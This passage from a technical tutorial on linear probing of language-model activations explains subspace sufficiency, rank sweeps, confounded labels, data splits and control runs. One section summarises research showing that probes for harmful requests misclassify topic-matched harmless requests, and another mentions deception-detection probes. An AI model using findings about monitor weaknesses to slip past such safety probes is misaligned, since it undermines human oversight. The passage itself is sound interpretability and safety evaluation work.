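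The number of gradient directions needs a limit. A vocabulary usually has more words than an activation has coordinates, so the directions for all the words can span the whole space, which would make the gap zero for any label.

### Methods that fit the label

The simplest supervised method averages the activations in each class and takes the directions that connect the averages, ignoring the shape of the noise around them. In the earlier two-coordinate code, the first coordinate is the label plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the class-mean subspace is the direction (1, 0). That direction gives a gap of 31 points, even though (1, −1) gives none.

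Partial least squares chooses the direction *w* whose projection has the greatest covariance with the label. If the rows of *X* are the mean-centered activations and *y* lists the mean-centered labels, *w* is proportional to *X*ᵀ*y*. The method then removes what this component explains and repeats on the rest. For a yes-or-no label, the first component is the class-mean direction again, so it also gives a gap of 31 points in the two-coordinate code. Adding the second component closes the gap because the two components span the whole plane.

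Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) explain in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* that when coordinates are correlated, a subspace may need several components to predict a label that depends on only one direction, meaning a single weighted sum of the coordinates. The later components improve the prediction without corresponding to separate causes, so the number of components is a poor measure of how many directions the model uses to represent the label.

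Reduced-rank regression optimises prediction more directly. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* uses a regularised version to predict brain activity, with these steps:

1. Fit an ordinary regularised regression from the activations *X* to a set of outputs *Y*, which gives weights *W* and predictions *XW*.
2. Find the *k* directions among the outputs that account for most of the predictions, and collect them as the columns of a matrix *V*ₖ.
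3. Take the span of the columns of *WV*ₖ as the subspace of activation space.
4. Project the activations onto it and fit a new regression.

For a label with *K* classes, *Y* could have one column per class. With a single output column, the subspace has rank 1.

A rank-constrained probe learns the subspace and the classifier together. Its weight matrix is a product *AB*, where *A* reduces the activation to *r* numbers and *B* turns those numbers into class scores. Because training adjusts both matrices, a gap means that rank *r* is too low for this kind of classifier, unless training failed to find the best subspace.

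Applying the constraint after training instead of during it can change the conclusion. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes linear maps that translate GPT-2's intermediate activations into predictions of its final output. Cutting a trained full-rank map down to rank 64 raised its error by 54%, while a map trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank one. The first result alone would suggest that 64 directions lose a lot of information. The choice of subspace also mattered, since projecting the full map onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the error more than tenfold.

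Directions can be taken ready-made from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training it requires no labels, but the experimenter then uses labels to select the most informative features. When Delisle and Tan trained probes on selected GPT-2 features for their four tasks, average accuracy was 59.1% with one feature, 75.1% with 20 and 79.0% with 100, compared with 80.0% on the full activation. Twenty random features gave 47.8%.

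Since five directions are enough for any of those tasks, the slow rise reflects how the dictionary divides up the space. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than half of its features reappeared, so another dictionary would divide the space differently. An autoencoder also sets most features to zero for any given input. This step is nonlinear, so the comparison isn't strictly between an activation and its projection, and the rule that linear probes gain nothing from a projection doesn't apply.

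### Circularity

If an experimenter trains a linear probe and uses the span of its weight vectors as the subspace, the gap between the two accuracies on the same data must be zero, because the probe makes the same predictions when restricted to that span. This holds even if the probe learned only noise, as it would from randomly shuffled labels.

The problem is worse if you also use the test items to choose the subspace. For example, with 1,000 texts, shuffled labels and activations of 5,120 coordinates, you can fit a direction that separates the two labels perfectly. A new probe trained on the projections of 500 texts onto that direction then predicts the meaningless labels of the other 500 with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the full activations of the same 500 texts is about 50% accurate, so the gap is −50 points, and the subspace looks much better than the full activations.

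The experimenter can avoid this problem by fitting the subspace on data not used in the comparison, then freezing it before training either probe. This requires separate sets of items for fitting the subspace, training the probes and testing them. If the experimenter also chooses the rank based on accuracy, that choice requires its own data. With these splits, the subspace probe benefits indirectly from more labelled items than the full probe does, which can make the gap slightly negative.

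Testing on fresh items is enough to rule out overfitting, but those items share any quirks of the original texts. A subspace fitted to sentences like "Greg is a nurse" might depend on that word order, which testing it on "The nurse is Greg" would reveal. Fitting it to sentences about nurses and physicists, then testing it on sentences about bakers and pilots, would show whether it depends on particular jobs.

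Every step that uses the labels has to follow the same rule. Delisle and Tan tuned their feature probes by cross-validation, holding out each part of the training data in turn, and repeated the feature selection each time without the held-out part. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki apply the rule to significance tests. They shuffle the labels many times to see how well a subspace predicts by chance, and they repeat the whole fitting procedure for each shuffle. If they shuffled only after fitting the subspace, the test would not account for the advantage gained from fitting.

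The study of brain recordings, for example, learned a subspace for each participant from everyone else's recordings, froze it, and fitted only the final regression to that participant's data. In two of three datasets, these subspaces needed about as few dimensions as subspaces learned using the participant's own data. Subspaces transferred from a different dataset did less well, but still better than principal components transferred in the same way.

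A loss after such a transfer may occur because the subspace was too specific or because the new texts produce different activations. The brain study checked this by also transferring principal components, which depend on the texts but not on the recordings. Where the principal components transferred badly, the fitted subspaces tended to as well (correlation 0.58), so differences between the texts probably explain part of the loss.

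Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also fitted subspaces on one dataset and tested them on another, this time probing the complement. They ran four language models on maths problems in eleven languages. They built a rank-10 subspace from each language's average activation on 7,500 competition problems, then removed it from the activations for 250 simpler problems.

At selected middle layers, the accuracy of probes trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% at identifying the language in three of the models, but stayed at 95% in the fourth. Probes trained after the removal were more than 99.7% accurate throughout. The low scores therefore came from applying old probes to changed activations, which still contained almost all the information needed to identify the language.

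*LEACE* proves that a linear probe can learn a label only if the class averages differ. The languages' averages on the simpler problems must therefore still have differed outside the subspace, even though ten directions can contain every difference between the eleven averages on the original problems. If Punglia and colleagues had fitted and tested on a single dataset, they could have concluded that they had removed all the language information.

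### Sweeping the rank

Experimenters usually try many ranks, since each rank gives only one gap. At each rank they fit a new subspace and a new probe, then score the probe on the same test items. They plot accuracy against rank, with a horizontal line marking the probe's accuracy on full activations. The lowest rank at which the curve comes close enough to this line is an upper bound on how many directions are needed to capture the information.

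The historical model is Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They wanted to know whether activations encode a sentence's parse tree, which shows which word depends on which. In "The dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two steps apart. Their probe learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance

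‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

matches the number of steps between words *i* and *j*, for every pair of words in the sentence. If *B* has *k* rows, the probe uses a subspace of rank at most *k*.

With no limit on rank, a probe on the best layer of BERT-large, a language model from 2018, placed 82.5% of the tree's links correctly. Linking each word to the next would get 48.9% right, and a probe on word vectors passed through an untrained network got 59.8%. Hewitt and Manning then trained separate probes with different values of the maximum rank *k*. Accuracy stopped improving at a rank of 64 or 128, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 coordinates.

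Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used the sweep to define a minimum rank, the smallest at which some subspace is sufficient within a tolerance α of five percentage points. They tried every rank from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on, and at each rank trained a projection together with a small nonlinear classifier.

Part of speech, with 45 possible tags, needed between 4 and 10 dimensions in every tested layer of BERT and an older model, ELMo. A control task that gave each word an arbitrary tag needed 128 or 256 dimensions in seven of the eight layers, so the low rank for real tags wasn't just a result of how the activations were arranged or how flexible the classifier was. The control was less convincing for a third task, predicting which word another word depends on. That task took 11 to 21 dimensions, but so did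 an arbitrary version of it in many layers, perhaps because the arbitrary version had only three labels and was too easy.

The rank a sweep finds depends on the task, the classifier and how much accuracy loss is allowed. Hernandez and Andreas's 11 to 21 dimensions for dependency links therefore don't necessarily conflict with Hewitt and Manning's 64 or more. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe had to predict the distance between every pair of words, and their figure allowed no loss of accuracy.

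The tolerance alone can make a large difference. In the earlier code with sixteen noisy copies of a label, a probe restricted to individual neurons needs nine neurons to come within five points of full accuracy and fourteen to come within one point. A significance test can give a different answer again. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used word embeddings to predict how pleasant people find words. The share of variance explained barely rose after the second component, from 0.601 to 0.619 and then 0.625, and common rules would have stopped at two. Their test still found clear evidence of signal in the third and fourth components. When the curve is flat, further directions add little accuracy but can still contain signal.

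A linear probe for a yes-or-no label reads a single direction, so with the best subspace at each rank, accuracy doesn't improve beyond rank 1. If accuracy rises slowly with rank, that only shows that the fitting method is missing the right direction. Testing a range of ranks is more informative for labels with many values, for nonlinear probes, and for outputs such as brain activity, where hundreds of measurements could each depend on a different direction.

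The brain study shows how much the method matters in that case. It covered three datasets, and the one with the most electrodes had 1,330, in nine people who listened to a half-hour podcast. It defined the necessary rank as the number of dimensions needed to reach 99% of maximum performance across recording sites ranging from well predicted to badly predicted. Reduced-rank regression recovered full performance with 1–3% of the activation's dimensions (20 on average for the podcast), while principal components generally needed hundreds. The curve for principal components alone would have suggested that the useful information was spread over ten times as many directions as were needed.

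Comparing two kinds of language model gives further evidence that variance is a poor guide to rank. Transformers use attention to draw on the whole text so far, while state-space models compress it into a fixed-size memory. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found that a single direction dominates the variance in transformers such as Pythia, whereas variance is spread much more evenly in state-space models such as Mamba. If variance determined how compactly a model stores facts, the two kinds of model should need different ranks.

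Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this with sentences from Wikipedia that state a fact about something, such as its capital or genre. They trained rank-constrained probes to identify the answer from the activation at its last token. At equal rank, the probes were about equally accurate in both kinds of model and at all layers. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts in both kinds of model when they kept only the largest principal components or removed them.

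These results are good evidence that the two kinds of model need similar ranks for this label, but the label is ambiguous. The probe had to predict the answer from an activation taken at the answer's last token, so it could succeed by identifying the word, without any information about which fact the sentence stated.

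## How correlated labels create or hide a gap

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's label is an extreme case of a confounded label, meaning one that correlates, in the data used, with another property the activations also encode. Such a correlation can raise full accuracy and subspace accuracy by different amounts, so a gap can appear or vanish with no change in how the network stores the label.

### A worked example

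Suppose a label *Y* and a second property *Z* each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and agree in 90% of the data. The activation has two coordinates. The first, *u*, equals *Y* 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of *Z*. The second, *v*, always equals *Z*.

In 18% of all items, *v* is right about *Y* and *u* is wrong (0.9 × 0.2). The reverse is true in only 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so the best full probe relies only on *v* and scores 90%. A probe on *v* alone gets the same score, so *v* looks sufficient. A probe on *u* alone scores 80%, and the 10-point gap suggests that information about *Y* is spread beyond *u*.

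Now balance the data so that *Y* and *Z* agree in exactly half of the items, and train the probes again.

| Probe | Accuracy, 90% agreement | Gap | Accuracy, balanced data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 90% | | 80% | |
| *v* alone | 90% | 0 | 50% | 30 points |
| *u* alone | 80% | 10 points | 80% | 0 |

Both conclusions reverse, although the network is the same. The correlation had hidden a 30-point gap for *v* and created a 10-point gap for *u*. If the experimenter freezes the original full probe instead of retraining it, its accuracy on the balanced data falls to 50%, because it still follows *v*.

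The data for fitting the subspace has to be balanced too. In the confounded data, the class averages differ by 1.2 along *u* and by 1.6 along *v*, so the class-mean direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the sign of the projection always matches *v*. If the experimenter keeps this subspace and balances only the data for the probes, the probe on full activations scores 80%, while a logistic-regression probe on the subspace scores 50% and the best possible threshold gives 65%. Using *u* alone as the subspace would have closed the gap, so the gap doesn't show that the label needs more than one direction.

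Someone who can't collect balanced data can at least report accuracy separately for items where *Y* and *Z* agree and items where they disagree. The original full probe scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while the probe on *u* scores 80% on both. The drawback is that the second group is small, with only about 100 of every 1,000 test items.

### The same problem in binding data

Suppose each prompt describes a nurse and a physicist, then asks about one of them, and the label is that person's job. Greg is the nurse in 90% of the prompts that ask about him, and Laura is the physicist in 90% of those that ask about her. If the activation encodes only the name in the question, a probe on the full activation scores 90%, and so does a probe on the single direction that encodes the name. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model represents the binding between person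 and job in a single direction, when the activation contains only the name.

If each name goes with each job equally often, both probes fall to 50%. The gap is still zero, so it means something only when full accuracy is clearly above what the names and jobs could give by themselves. (Work on images makes this comparison with a baseline that knows only which features are present.)

A probe can also rely on order of mention instead of binding. If Greg always comes first, the probe can get the answer from the order of the jobs. Token position is a related shortcut, because language models also encode how far into the text a name occurs. If the nurse is always the first person in the text, a probe on the activation at a person's name can use this position to tell the jobs apart.

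If the order of the names and the order of the jobs vary independently, neither order alone predicts whether Greg is the nurse. The two orders together still do in texts of this form, because Greg is the nurse exactly when "Greg" and "nurse" are both first or both second. Texts such as "Greg met Laura. The latter is a nurse and the former is a physicist" break this pattern.

### How strong the correlation has to be

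In the worked example, the best full probe switches from *u* to *v* when *Y* and *Z* agree more than 80% of the time, because *u* encodes *Y* with 80% accuracy. At 70% agreement, the probe still uses *u* and scores 80%, so the correlation doesn't make its predictions worse. If *u* were 95% accurate, the probe would switch only above 95% agreement. It therefore takes a stronger correlation to make the probe switch when the activations encode the label well than when they encode it weakly, as they may with binding.

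Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured this effect in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, which gave them exact labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They made two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating sentences that had both. They scored each probe by correlating its output with the true label on 1,007 other sentences, then averaged the scores over concepts.

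The probes' scores stayed about level up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts, and got worse beyond that. For two balanced yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of items. Probes still did better than every kind of sparse autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.9. One kind of autoencoder was trained on the differences between pairs of activations whose concepts differ. Its scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, as the theory behind it predicts.

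When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues note that even a couple of exceptions make separation possible in theory, but using them does little to improve an ordinary probe's accuracy. In the worked example, the exceptions make up 10% of the data, and the most accurate probe still gets all of them wrong.

### Why balancing the label is not enough

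Experimenters often balance the label so that half of the items are positive. This sets chance accuracy at 50% but doesn't remove any correlation between the label and other properties.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such correlations. They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, in the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. Each probe had 50 training images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object.

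The second probe's training set contained no pictures of the object, yet the probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the standard probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Using the second probe's direction as the subspace would have left a gap of only about seven points and made the subspace look nearly sufficient.

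Much of the shared signal seems to come from backgrounds, such as the pasture around a horse. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The odd look of the edited pictures may have contributed to this fall but probably wasn't the main cause, because the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59% on the same pictures.

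### Crossing all label values

The most direct remedy is to cross the label with the other property, including every combination of their values equally often. For binding, that means pairing every name with every job in every order. With 20 names and 20 jobs, there are 144,400 ways to fill in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" without repeating a name or a job, so experimenters usually test only a sample, which leaves small correlations by chance. Some combinations may also be so unnatural that the model processes them differently from ordinary text.

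Splitting a crossed dataset at random can bring a correlation back. Suppose it contains 20 statements about India, of which 10 are true. If the training set happens to get 9 true and 7 false ones, the test set gets 1 true and 3 false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth is right on only one of the four test items. This is probably why some probes scored well below 50% on a version of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, a language model whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. The probes were trained on a few thousand statements about cities, balanced as a whole but split at random. Balancing each combination of labels within both sets avoids the problem.

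### Properties that stay constant

A result about language models suggests that a property can mislead a probe even when it has the same value in every item and so can't be correlated with the label.

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no properties is true when exactly one of them is true. If a network encodes each property along its own direction, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the exclusive-or true at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the others. A linear probe can get three of the corners right, for 75% accuracy, but a higher score requires a third direction.

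LLaMA-2-13B appears to have such directions even for pairs of properties whose exclusive-or has no obvious use. In one test on statements about cities, half started with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Half of all the statements contained "not". A linear probe at the final full stop identified the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" with nearly perfect accuracy.

Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. In another language model, probes for the name at the start of a product review and for the review's sentiment each scored above 90%. Probes for the exclusive-or of the two scored at most 75%, which a probe can reach without a third direction for the exclusive-or. In Pythia-70M, exclusive-or probes scored above 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

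It is also unclear why the directions exist. The model may compute many combinations early on because the ones it will need are not yet determined. Alternatively, the directions may be a side effect. If the network represents one property slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, a probe can detect the combination from that difference.

A network needs at least about 2^(*n*/2) coordinates to make the exclusive-or of every subset of *n* properties linearly decodable. With 5,120 coordinates, that allows at most 24 properties, so a model that represents more than that can make only some of the combinations linearly decodable.

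Suppose the activation has one coordinate for property *a*, with values ±1, and another for the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, with values ±*s*. If *b* is false throughout the training data, the exclusive-or is true exactly when *a* is. The class-mean direction is then (1, *s*), and the probe's score is (1 + *s*²)*a*. In new data where *b* is true, the second coordinate changes sign and the score becomes (1 − *s*²)*a*.

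If *s* = 1, the two parts cancel and the probe is useless on the new data. If *s* = 0.5, the score keeps the right sign but shrinks to 60% of its former size, so noise causes more errors. The accuracy gap for this direction is zero as long as *b* stays false. If *b* is then true and false equally often and *s* = 1, a new full probe still reaches 100% accuracy, while a new probe on the same direction reaches 75%.

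In practice, probes often work on data that differs from their training set, which suggests that *s* is usually well below 1. Results from LLaMA-2-13B are consistent with this. The features "contains not" and "starts with Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth onwards. A probe for whether a statement was true, trained on statements starting with "Alice:", also worked on those starting with "Bob:". Transfer from plain statements to negated ones was weaker.

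This matters especially in binding experiments. In texts like "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the exclusive-or of "Greg comes first" and "nurse comes first" is false exactly when Greg is the nurse. So an experimenter who includes every combination of the two orders could still find a direction that predicts the job, even if the model only combines two facts about word order.

### Held-out combinations

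Another remedy is to keep some pairings of values out of training and test only on those. If a probe has learned to detect the occupation "nurse" from sentences about Laura and others, it should also classify Greg as a nurse, even if no training sentence called him one. A probe that relied on names would fail this test.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested probes this way on artificial activations that mixed many concepts into fewer coordinates. Each activation contained a few active concepts and was labeled by whether a target concept's value was above a threshold. The target occurred only alongside concepts from one half of the list in training, and only alongside concepts from the other half in testing.

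With 100 concepts, ten active at a time, and 47 coordinates, a linear probe scored 0.68 on the held-out combinations and sparse coding scored 0.88. Sparse coding learns a dictionary of directions, then runs a separate search for each activation to find the few directions that best explain it. In a second set of tests, with up to 500 concepts, the linear probe scored 0.83 and sparse coding scored 0.92. When the search used the correct dictionary, it scored about 0.97, so the activations did contain the information. With many more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn a good dictionary and scored below the linear probe.

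The probe failed for two reasons. Concepts from the second half of the list had occurred in training only when the target was absent, so they counted as evidence against it. There were also more concepts than coordinates, so the concepts' directions overlapped, and a boundary that is flat in concept space could be curved in activation space. A linear probe can fit the part of a curved boundary that the training combinations cover and still be wrong elsewhere.

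Using a sparse autoencoder's features as the subspace would not have solved the problem, since probes on those features did no better than probes on the activations. In the abstract of the conference version, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed this to the encoder, which computes all the features in one step. In the updated text, they attribute it to the directions the autoencoder learned, because replacing the encoder with a search over the same dictionary of directions helped little.

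Holding out combinations also creates a correlation. If there are only two names and two jobs, and the experimenter keeps "Greg is a physicist" out of training, every Greg in the training data is a nurse. A probe that learns this will score below chance on the held-out sentences even if the activations encode binding well. With 20 jobs and one held-out job per name, a name predicts the job much less well. A low score on held-out combinations may therefore reflect either this correlation or poor encoding of binding. A high score is still good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on the particular shortcut that the split removes.

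The method has barely been tried on natural text with known concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that withholds combinations of this kind. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, linear probes scored 95.6% and sparse coding scored 95.8%, but those tasks don't withhold combinations, so they could not have revealed the failure.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two items have different labels but are otherwise as similar as possible. The original Greg and Laura text and the version with the jobs swapped form a matched pair for binding.

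Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used matched pairs to test probes for harmful requests in five language models. In ordinary training data, harm is correlated with topic, because harmful requests mention things like malware and harmless ones mostly don't. Schwarz took the difference between the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and scored each activation by its position along that direction. He then tested this score on pairs of requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation.

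On the broad data, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6–99.9% of the time, depending on the model. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, the figure fell to 70–86%. Thresholds set on the broad data still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. More flexible probes trained on the broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

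The activations did contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In the three models where Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs, the classifiers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 98% of the time on pairs kept out of training. These classifiers used activations from a different layer and token position than the original probes, so the improvement isn't purely the result of better training labels.

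Text-only classifiers based on word and character counts did little better than chance on the matched pairs when trained on the broad data. When trained on matched pairs, they reached about 95% accuracy, and adding activations gave no measurable improvement. Matching had not removed all the cues in the wording. The two requests in a pair had to ask for different things, so they used different words, and those differences were regular enough to predict the label. The probes' success on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence that the models represent harm beyond the wording.

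Swapped binding texts are better matched in this respect, because a classifier based on word counts can't beat 50% on them. But their word order still differs, and a text classifier that checks for "Greg is a nurse" would classify them perfectly. A fair text-only control for binding therefore has to include word order and short phrases. Both texts in a pair also have to go into the same part of the data split, as they did in Schwarz's tests, so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of training items.

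### Conditioning on the second property

When the data can't be balanced, the experimenter can use Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, with *Z* as the baseline, to measure how much the activation adds once *Z* is known.

In the worked example, a probe given *Z* is 90% accurate with or without *u*. Adding *u* does improve the log probability, by 0.10 bits, because the prediction becomes more certain when *u* agrees with *Z* and less certain when it doesn't. Adding *v* improves neither measure. Conditioning on *Z* therefore identifies the right coordinate, but only if the score reflects confidence as well as correctness. Conditioning also understates how much *u* encodes, since *u* carries 0.28 bits about *Y* in the balanced data.

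In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) control for correlated properties with an encoding probe, a regression that predicts the activation from a list of known properties rather than the other way around. They remove one property at a time, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the activation's variance is unexplained.

In the worked example with 90% agreement, a regression on *Y* and *Z* leaves 32% of the variance unexplained. Removing *Y* raises this to 38%, and removing *Z* raises it to 50%. If *u* were pure noise, removing *Y* would make no difference. The regression thus shows that the activation encodes *Y* separately from *Z*, which the full probe's accuracy could not.

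Shen and colleagues applied this to grammatical categories, which are hard to separate from word identity because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. In BERT and in wav2vec2, a speech model, removing the grammatical properties from the regression left more variance unexplained, even when it had a vector for each word. Removing the word vectors left even more unexplained. The models seem to encode some grammar beyond the words themselves, although the word vectors may not capture everything about a word's identity.

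In the top layers of a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, a probe could still recognise speech sounds better than chance, but removing the sounds from the regression made almost no difference. As with principal components, variance is a poor guide to what a probe can decode, so the encoding probe can't replace the accuracy gap as a test of sufficiency, though it can help show which property a subspace encodes. For binding, the regression could include the names, the jobs and the pairings, and removing the pairings would show whether the activation contains more than the separate names and jobs.

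Conditioning controls only for properties the experimenter has measured. The encoding probe's results also depend on how many numbers represent each property, and its linear version misses nonlinear relationships.

### Correlations the model itself learned

Balancing the probe's data doesn't remove a correlation the model learned in its own training. If most nurses in the training text were women, the model's activation for Laura may lean towards "nurse" before the prompt mentions any job.

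Suppose a model's job coordinate is *J* + 0.5*N* plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Here *J* is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a physicist, *N* is +1 for a woman's name and −1 for a man's, and a second coordinate records *N* exactly. The prompts pair each job equally often with women's and men's names. A probe on the job coordinate then scores 93% when the job fits the stereotype and 69% when it doesn't, which averages to 81%. A probe on the full activations can subtract half of the second coordinate and scores 84% in both cases. The three-point gap arises because the direction that best recovers the job is a mixture of the two coordinates, not because of how the prompts were sampled.

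The steering experiments of Mueller and colleagues also suggest that balanced data has a limited effect on what a model has learned. For each concept, they chose the autoencoder feature most correlated with it, set that feature to five times its maximum value, and used probes at the last layer to see which concepts changed. Changing one feature often shifted unrelated concepts, even when the correlation in the autoencoder's training data was only 0.1. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features doesn't explain the shifts in unrelated concepts. Associations inside the language model are one possible cause, but the experiment did not isolate them.

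## Measuring the gap

Even with balanced data, the gap depends on how the experimenter divides the data and tunes the two probes.

### Dividing the data

Suppose an experimenter has 4,000 texts like the one about Greg and Laura. One workable split is 1,500 texts to fit the subspace, 1,500 to train the probes, 500 to choose the layer, rank and regularisation, and 500 for testing. The experimenter tests both probes on the same 500 test texts, and only after making every choice.

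Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. Punglia and colleagues divided their 250 maths problems into five parts for cross-validation, and kept all eleven translations of each problem in the same part.

Splitting related items between the training and test sets can ruin the measurement. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired items. In one item of each pair, the supplied text contradicts what the model has memorised, and in the other it doesn't. With a random split, a probe at layer 8 scored 0.244, well below chance, because the training set contained near-copies of test items with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same set raised the score to 0.56.

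Choosing a layer requires separate data because the best of many layers can score well by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a language model has answered a medical question correctly. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, where 0.5 is chance, but the best layer of one model reached 0.622.

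The measured gap will tend to be too large if the experimenter picks the layer where the full probe does best on the test items, and it will be too small if they pick the layer with the smallest gap. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by choosing a layer on validation data and reusing it for every test set. Measuring a gap also requires using the same layer for both probes.

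### Regularisation and negative gaps

Regularisation penalises large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise. The full probe has more weights and usually needs a stronger penalty, so the experimenter should tune the penalty separately for each probe. A shared penalty that suits the subspace probe may let the full probe overfit, which makes the gap too small or even negative.

An experimenter can check whether a negative gap comes from too little data by plotting full accuracy against the number of training items. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions was 58.7% accurate with 80 training examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320, so more data would probably have added little. If full accuracy is still rising steeply at the largest training size, the measured gap probably understates what the subspace is missing.

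Tuning the regression penalty doesn't always remove a negative gap. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, regressions often did better at low rank even though cross-validation had set their penalties. Regressions on principal components showed no such improvement, so reducing the number of dimensions was not enough by itself. The fitted subspace probably helped by keeping the directions that predicted brain activity and dropping the rest.

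A negative gap can also appear when the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, because the subspace may leave out directions that cause the full probe to make errors. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a small set of principal components transfers to new kinds of deception data. But that set is hard to find, and choosing components by their weights in a trained probe gave no improvement over probing the full activation.

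### Comparison runs

The two accuracies are hard to interpret without some further runs on the same test items.

| Run | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces of the same rank | Any subspace of this size would do as well |
| The complement | The label can also be recovered outside the subspace |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure produces high accuracy even when there is nothing to find |
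| A control task | The probe succeeds by memorising arbitrary labels |
| An untrained network | The architecture passes on enough of the input without any learning |
| The input embedding layer | The words alone give the label |

A single random subspace may be unusually good or bad, so the comparison needs more than one. If *r* of *B* random subspaces do at least as well as the learned one, the *p*-value is (1 + *r*)/(*B* + 1). With 20 random subspaces, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.048.

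*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, such as the arbitrary word tags that Hernandez and Andreas used. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising the words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a full probe scores 95% on the real task and 85% on the control, while a subspace probe scores 90% and 60%. The gap in real-task accuracy is only 5 points, but selectivity is 10 points for the full probe and 30 for the subspace probe.

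That rise may occur because the projection removed the information about which word is present, which lowers control accuracy even if the probe is just as able to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes ran on an untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

Probes can score surprisingly high on untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

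An untrained network still mixes words and positions, and a probe can use the result. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the output layer of a random two-layer network, which amounts to fitting a linear probe. The network reached 92.3% accuracy at judging whether brackets were balanced, but only 17.7% on a task closer to binding, which required recalling which value had followed a given marker. When they trained the input embeddings too, both scores rose to 100%. A comparison with an untrained network therefore depends on which parts of that network are random. If the untrained network shows the same gap as the trained one, the gap may come from the input and the architecture rather than from anything the trained network learned.

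Probing the input embeddings is a more direct test of whether the network had to compute anything. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Gemma 3 1B for the sentiment of short sentences. The probe was 100% accurate on the input embeddings, even though the test adjectives had not appeared in the probe's training data. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy fell to 50% at the embeddings, but it rose through the early layers and reached 100% at layer 8.

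For binding, the result of this test depends on how the experimenter combines the token embeddings. The two versions of the Greg and Laura text contain the same words, so their average input embeddings are identical and a probe on the average can't exceed 50% accuracy. A probe on the concatenated embeddings can still use word order unless the dataset prevents it.

### Choosing the baseline

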